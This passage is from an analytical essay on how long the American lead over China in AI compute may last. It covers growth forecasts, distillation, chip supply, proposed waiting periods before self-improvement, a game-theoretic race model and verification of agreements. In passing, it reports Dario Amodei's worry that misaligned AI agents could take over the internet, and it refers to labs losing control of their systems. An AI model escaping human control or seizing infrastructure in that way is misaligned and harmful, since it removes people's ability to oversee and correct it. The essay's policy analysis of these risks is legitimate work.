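Published long-range projections are near the top of this table. The International Energy Agency forecasts, according to Caixin Global, that data-centre capacity will grow by about 14 per cent a year in the United States and 19 per cent in China. That difference moves the forecast lead by one month by 2030. If both rates continued, China would reach the American level around 2040. The AI Futures Project's newer figures imply that China's stock of AI compute will grow about 11 per cent a year faster than America's until the end of the decade. The United States would then still have about five times as much as China, which would catch up around 2046 at the same pace.

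Vanguard's consensus capex figures for American hyperscalers are nearly flat and run to 2030, but Moody's figures for China end in 2027. If Chinese capex kept growing 18 per cent a year, the rate Moody's figures imply for 2027, it would reach about $270 billion in 2030, and the ratio of American to Chinese spending would fall from 6 to 4.3. Even if the ratio of compute fell by as much, which would take years, the forecast American lead would shrink by only 1.6 months at the baseline growth rate.

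That growth rate is unlikely to last into the 2030s. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow the growth in chip production from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 times after 2027. Europe 2031 projects that the world's total AI compute will be growing only 1.25 times a year by 2031. If the leading lab's compute grew at that rate and algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 3.75 times a year. The table compares the two periods, assuming the ratio between labs falls in line with the AI Futures Project's national shares.

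| | 2027 to 2028 | Early 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio between leading labs | 16 | 10.6 |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 13 times | 3.75 times |
| Lead from compute alone | 13 months | 21 months |
| Months lost if the ratio halves | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Months lost from a 30% American cut for one year | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The American lead is longer in the early 2030s, even though China has caught up somewhat in compute. A lasting change in the ratio of US to Chinese compute also shifts the lead about twice as much then as it would earlier. A one-year spending cut shifts it less than it would earlier, because each year's additions are a smaller part of the compute stock.

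If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, effective compute would grow by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, and the formula would give a lead of six years. That result means little, because the ratio would almost certainly change within those six years.

The more important difference is that China could have a large domestic supply of advanced chips by then. In the earlier example, where China matches American compute additions from 2031, the ratio of US to Chinese compute falls to about 2 to 1 by the end of 2032. If China's leading lab kept its present share of the country's compute, it would still be about 13 months behind on compute alone. But if China pooled two-thirds of its compute in one project and the leading American lab still had a fifth of US compute, the Chinese project would have 1.7 times as much compute as the American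 lab. The American lab would need a third of US compute to match it.

In 2027 or 2028, China would need pooling, a large supply of American chips and an American cutback to match the US in compute. In the early 2030s, pooling and a breakthrough in chipmaking would be enough to put it ahead. But the breakthrough would have to come soon, and Chinese lithography machines probably won't be ready by 2030.

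### What the formula leaves out

Progress is less smooth than the formula implies. The gaps Epoch AI has measured since 2023 vary by as much as ten months. A one-year cut in US spending would shorten the lead by 0.9 months, which is too little to detect in those measurements.

Some capabilities may also require a minimum amount of training compute. If an important kind of model needed a larger training run than any Chinese lab could manage, China would have to wait until it had built a large enough cluster, rather than getting the model a few months later. A small change in compute could have a large effect on the lead near such a minimum and almost none elsewhere.

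The lead would be longer if Chinese labs were slow to copy new methods. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and Chinese labs learn of improvements three months late, the lead grows by about 1.3 months. A seven-month delay would lengthen it by three months instead.

A larger omission is AI that does AI research. The Whitfill model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own development without more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) allows progress to accelerate. In its main calibration, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Research also becomes ten times as productive between when AI automates machine-learning engineering and when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

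Suppose an American lab takes a year to get from the first of those points to the second. A Chinese lab with a sixteenth of the compute reaches the first point 6.5 months after the American lab and gets no further help from American models. In this model, the Chinese lab would reach the second point about 17 months after the American lab, because at any date it works at a quarter of the speed the American lab would have at the same level of capability. If distillation were still worth a fourfold increase in chips, the lag would be about 9.5 months. Under the formula, the lag would stay at 6.5 months.

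This kind of feedback makes an early lead more valuable but adds little to the delay caused by a one-year spending cut. With 17 per cent less compute throughout that year, the American lab would arrive about 0.8 months late, close to the formula's result. A pooled Chinese project would gain more, particularly if it reached the first point at about the same time as the American leader.

The assumptions are also related to one another. Tighter American policy could cut China off from both rented chips and American models, and the loss of compute would make distillation less useful. A mistake about Chinese memory production would affect the forecasts of Huawei's output, China's total compute and the value of H200 sales. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on IFP's figures and a growth rate that fits them. If the true ratio is between 8 and 32 and the growth rate is between 4.5 and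 13, the lead from compute alone could be between 10 and 28 months.

A war over Taiwan could change the supply of chips more than any spending decision. Dean put TSMC's share of its market at about 90 per cent. If American companies lost 90 per cent of their planned additions for a year, their stock would be half the planned size, which would shorten the American lead by 3.2 months if China's supply were unaffected. But 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, and TSMC makes most of those too. If China could add only the 1.1 million H100e its own factories make in a year, the lead would shrink by about 1.2 months instead.

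A longer war would help China more, since its factories would keep adding chips while the American stock hardly grew. But the fighting could also damage Chinese factories, cut off imported equipment and materials, or lead either government to seize private data centres for military use. The formula can't estimate those effects, because they would change who controls the chips and what they are used for.

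## What the projected gap implies for racing and slowing down

American officials and AI companies disagree about whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead, though both sides cite similar estimates of that lead. They disagree mostly about what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down.

### The argument that every month counts

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he argued that the country must not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

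Sacks's figure is close to the measured gap. His conclusion also requires that Chinese developers keep up their present pace, so that each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month, and that losing the lead would do serious harm.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow down but shares the second concern. He thinks a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a slightly better model would produce military dominance, which also requires factories, minerals and trained forces. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that the winner takes all, noting that the most-used model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every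 month in 2025. This is good evidence that commercial leads are short, though it doesn't show much about military leads.

80,000 Hours also notes that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Selling China a million H200s would shorten the US lead by about a month, according to the calculation in the previous section. His position on chips is hard to reconcile with his argument about speed, although that argument could still be right.

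### A follower that slows when the leader slows

80,000 Hours draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. Chinese developers keep the gap to about six months by using American chips and learning from American models, so they might slow down too if American developers did.

The newsletter AI Under Heaven gives examples of this dependence. Chinese equivalents of new American models and features usually arrive four to six months later. A source told its author that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. It concludes that an American slowdown "may be no bad thing" while Chinese labs feel pressure to copy and Beijing approves. In August 2026 the Communist Party's theory magazine, *Qiushi*, defended distillation as legitimate.

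Chinese labs' dependence on American models supports this argument better than their dependence on chips does. If American labs release fewer models, Chinese labs have less to copy. But a slowdown doesn't remove any chips from China.

Chinese labs may also depend on American models to different degrees. Lin reports that Moonshot, speaking to Chinese media, credited Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denied that distillation was responsible. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked Moonshot to attempts to extract data from their models. If Moonshot's account is right, an American slowdown would hold it back less than 80,000 Hours expects.

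### Limits on American compute and methods

ChinaTalk examined the question in December 2026, starting from its estimates that China is six or seven months behind the US and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American advances to follow. It uses "drafting" for all the ways of following those advances, including distillation, after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind a leader.

ChinaTalk expects that if the United States limited what its labs can use, such as compute or AI that automates research, it would lose a large part of its lead but probably not all of it. If labs instead kept building at full speed but held new models back longer for safety tests, ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold and perhaps widen. It concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China.

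Its main reason in the first case is that capability grows with multiples of compute, which is also why a spending cut shortens the lead so little. As an extreme example, suppose American labs start with 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs and then add none, while algorithms in both countries become three times as efficient each year. The table shows how long Chinese labs would take to catch up, and how much progress American labs would have given up by then compared with the baseline pace (arithmetic).

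| Growth of Chinese labs' compute | If copying is worth four times the chips | With no help from American models |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times a year, OpenAI's growth in 2025 | Level after 11 months, with 6 months of progress given up | Level after 22 months, with 13 months given up |
| 1.9 times a year, IFP's forecast for China in 2027 | Level after 26 months, with 15 months given up | Level after 52 months, with 30 months given up |

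Copying can't take Chinese labs past the frontier, so the middle column shows only when they might get near it. ChinaTalk's conclusion looks safe if Chinese labs' compute grows only as fast as IFP expects China's compute to grow. It looks much weaker if the labs' compute can grow as fast as OpenAI's did.

The conclusion would also fail if China pooled its chips. If one project had two-thirds of the country's compute, the leading American lab would start with only 1.9 times as much. The Chinese project could then catch up in about a year without copying anything, even at the slower growth rate. An American freeze might give Beijing a reason to pool chips, because doing so would then offer a good chance of taking the lead.

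Limits on using AI for research could be riskier than limits on compute. The calculation assumes that progress depends on chips and ordinary improvements in algorithms. If AI greatly speeds up research and only American labs hold back from using it, a Chinese lab could catch up faster than any figure in the table.

### Later releases

In ChinaTalk's example of the second case, China gains about six months by learning from American models ("drafting"), and American labs delay releasing their models by an extra six months. Chinese labs then have about six months' fewer new models to learn from, so the balance may hardly change.

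In this example, a delay could also mislead officials who follow public rankings into thinking China was catching up when it was falling further behind. With ChinaTalk's two-month allowance for unreleased American models, the true gap is about nine months. Six more months of waiting could widen it to 13 or 14 months, the most ChinaTalk thinks China would trail without help. But the newest public American models would then be about eight months old, and subtracting those eight months from the true gap would make Chinese models appear only five or six months behind.

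Delaying a model's release would protect the lead less if thieves could copy the model before then. It would also make less difference if the new defences against distillation already kept Chinese labs from learning much from released models, because the lead should then grow even without a delay.

Of the options, delaying releases best protects the American lead but does the least to slow AI. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this isn't really a slowdown, since capabilities keep growing inside the labs. A delay could give companies time to prevent customers from misusing a model, but it would do much less to reduce the danger of a lab losing control of its own systems.

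### Whether the lead is long enough for an extra year or two

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make AI safer. If American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, a lead of seven or nine months would be too short, and a lead of 13 or 14 months would cover one year but not two.

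Kumari reports that Amodei thinks tighter export controls and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years. That may be too late, because he also worries that a group of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. Because the lead can grow by at most a month each month, it would take at least five months to grow from seven months to 12, and at least 17 to reach 24.

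Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effects:

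| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer period assume the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days.

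Even the longest of these delays is shorter than the current lead. Sacks's argument is therefore weak against a waiting period, which would leave the United States ahead even if China didn't slow down. It is much stronger against a two-year slowdown by the United States alone.

### What a race model predicts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how the distance between rivals affects safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

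A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team stops competing when the two are equal, which gives:

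**leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1**

The resulting chance of disaster falls as the gap grows:

| Gap between the top two teams (Δ) | Disaster if enmity is 1 | Disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The leader takes no precautions when rivals are level, but it can be completely safe and still win when it is far enough ahead. This supports the argument in Anthropic's 2028 paper that a large American lead would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. But halving the enmity between rivals improves safety as much as doubling the gap, so export controls that doubled both would make the leader no safer.

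### Where the US-China case differs from the model

The model fits the US-China case in some ways. Safety work can delay an AI model, and developers can roughly judge their rivals from released AI models. The two governments also distrust each other, so enmity is probably high. The model differs most from the US-China case in who is racing and how much one team's progress depends on another's.

The gap in the model is between the top two teams, which are usually both American companies. If they are only weeks apart, a seven-month lead over China does little to make the leader more careful. The model gives every team the same enmity, but an American company might mind losing to a Chinese developer much more than losing to an American one. In that case, China could still influence the company's choices. If not, coordination among American companies would improve safety more than a longer lead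 over China would. Amodei's plan includes such coordination, although he notes that parts of it would need government support to be legal.

Armstrong and colleagues also draw each team's capability independently in their model. But as ChinaTalk argues, Chinese developers' capability depends partly on what American developers release. An American lab that slows down may therefore lose less ground than the model implies.

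In the model, teams compete for one prize and each chooses its level of safety only once. Real AI companies release new systems every few months and can change their precautions after an accident. Chinese policymakers may also care more about wide use of AI than about being first to artificial general intelligence, as Chan argues. If so, they have less reason to match every American cut in safety.

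Amodei also challenges the assumption that safety always slows development. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of particular safety practices, which led rival companies to take an interest in those practices. That could reduce the disadvantage of being careful, but this is his account of his own company, and it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to offset competition.

### How forecasts could feed the race

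In the model, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when neither team knows either capability and 67 per cent when both teams know both (calculated from the paper's formulas). Knowing the gap makes the leader careful when the gap is large and reckless when it is small, and on average the second effect is stronger.

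If a forecast wrongly convinces American labs that China is close behind, they may take unnecessary risks. A published forecast can also help one side argue for more spending or tighter controls, and the other side may respond. Both governments have taken or considered steps that fit this pattern, but the evidence about their reasons is less clear.

| Step | Status | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
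| American licences for renting chips to Chinese companies | In force since November 2026 | Followed the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive |
| American sanctions over distillation | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility | Concern about distillation, which grew after Kimi K3 |
| Chinese restrictions on buying the H200 | In effect | To encourage the use of Chinese chips |
| Chinese limits on exporting AI models and training data | Officials reportedly discussed them with companies | Security, control and competitiveness |

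The second and fourth rows come from Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* is the source for the scandal's role in the licence rule. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* adds that several bills to restrict China's access to chips are before Congress, and that Nvidia said on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are.

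None of these examples shows a government acting because of a compute forecast. Kimi K3 and the Nvidia scandal had more visible effects. Forecasts may influence governments more slowly, by shaping how officials think about AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American controls partly to compute governance, the idea of controlling AI through access to computing power. It also describes a widespread belief that the first country to build something like AGI will win.

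There is better evidence for the effect on Chinese chipmaking. Tencent and Alibaba executives told investors that Chinese labs would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, and The Straits Times reports that the pressure could make this shift harder to reverse. If the shift succeeds, China will depend less on the United States, and a later American slowdown would hold China back less. The analyst Paul Triolo told Voice of America that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can handle long training runs.

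Predictions of a more drastic Chinese response are conjecture rather than reports of Chinese plans. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A large American lead could then be more dangerous than a small one, contrary to the race model, because China might act before the lead became permanent.

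Some Chinese commentators already distrust American calls to slow down. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, repeats comments that Chinese experts made to the Global Times. The telecoms expert Ma Jihua said of AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small counterexample to his claim. The comments don't show what the Chinese government thinks, but they suggest that an offer to slow down could be harder to believe when it comes with tighter export controls.

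### An agreement instead of a race

The AI Futures Project wrote in its essay on American compute that it would be "happiest if America and China stopped racing" and agreed on a framework for developing AI responsibly. Its main worry is AI that doesn't do what people intend. But for readers who care more about the race, it added that small differences in enforcing chip controls could decide which country dominates the future. That forecast could strengthen the case for racing.

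In his response to Amodei, Lifland says he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and try to slow China down too.

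Amodei also wants to work with China, but he expects a broad limit on the speed of AI development to be much harder to achieve because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Kumari reports that he would start with narrower agreements, such as bans on certain dangerous uses. An agreement would need either strong verification or a scope limited enough that a breach couldn't give one side an overwhelming military advantage.

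The size of the lead affects how good that verification must be. If American labs stopped completely and a Chinese project secretly continued at its present pace, it could catch up in about seven months, or 13 to 14 if it had relied heavily on new American models. CSIS has suggested that the United States might not discover a major secret Chinese advance for one or two years. On those estimates, inspectors would have to find violations much sooner than American intelligence might on its own.
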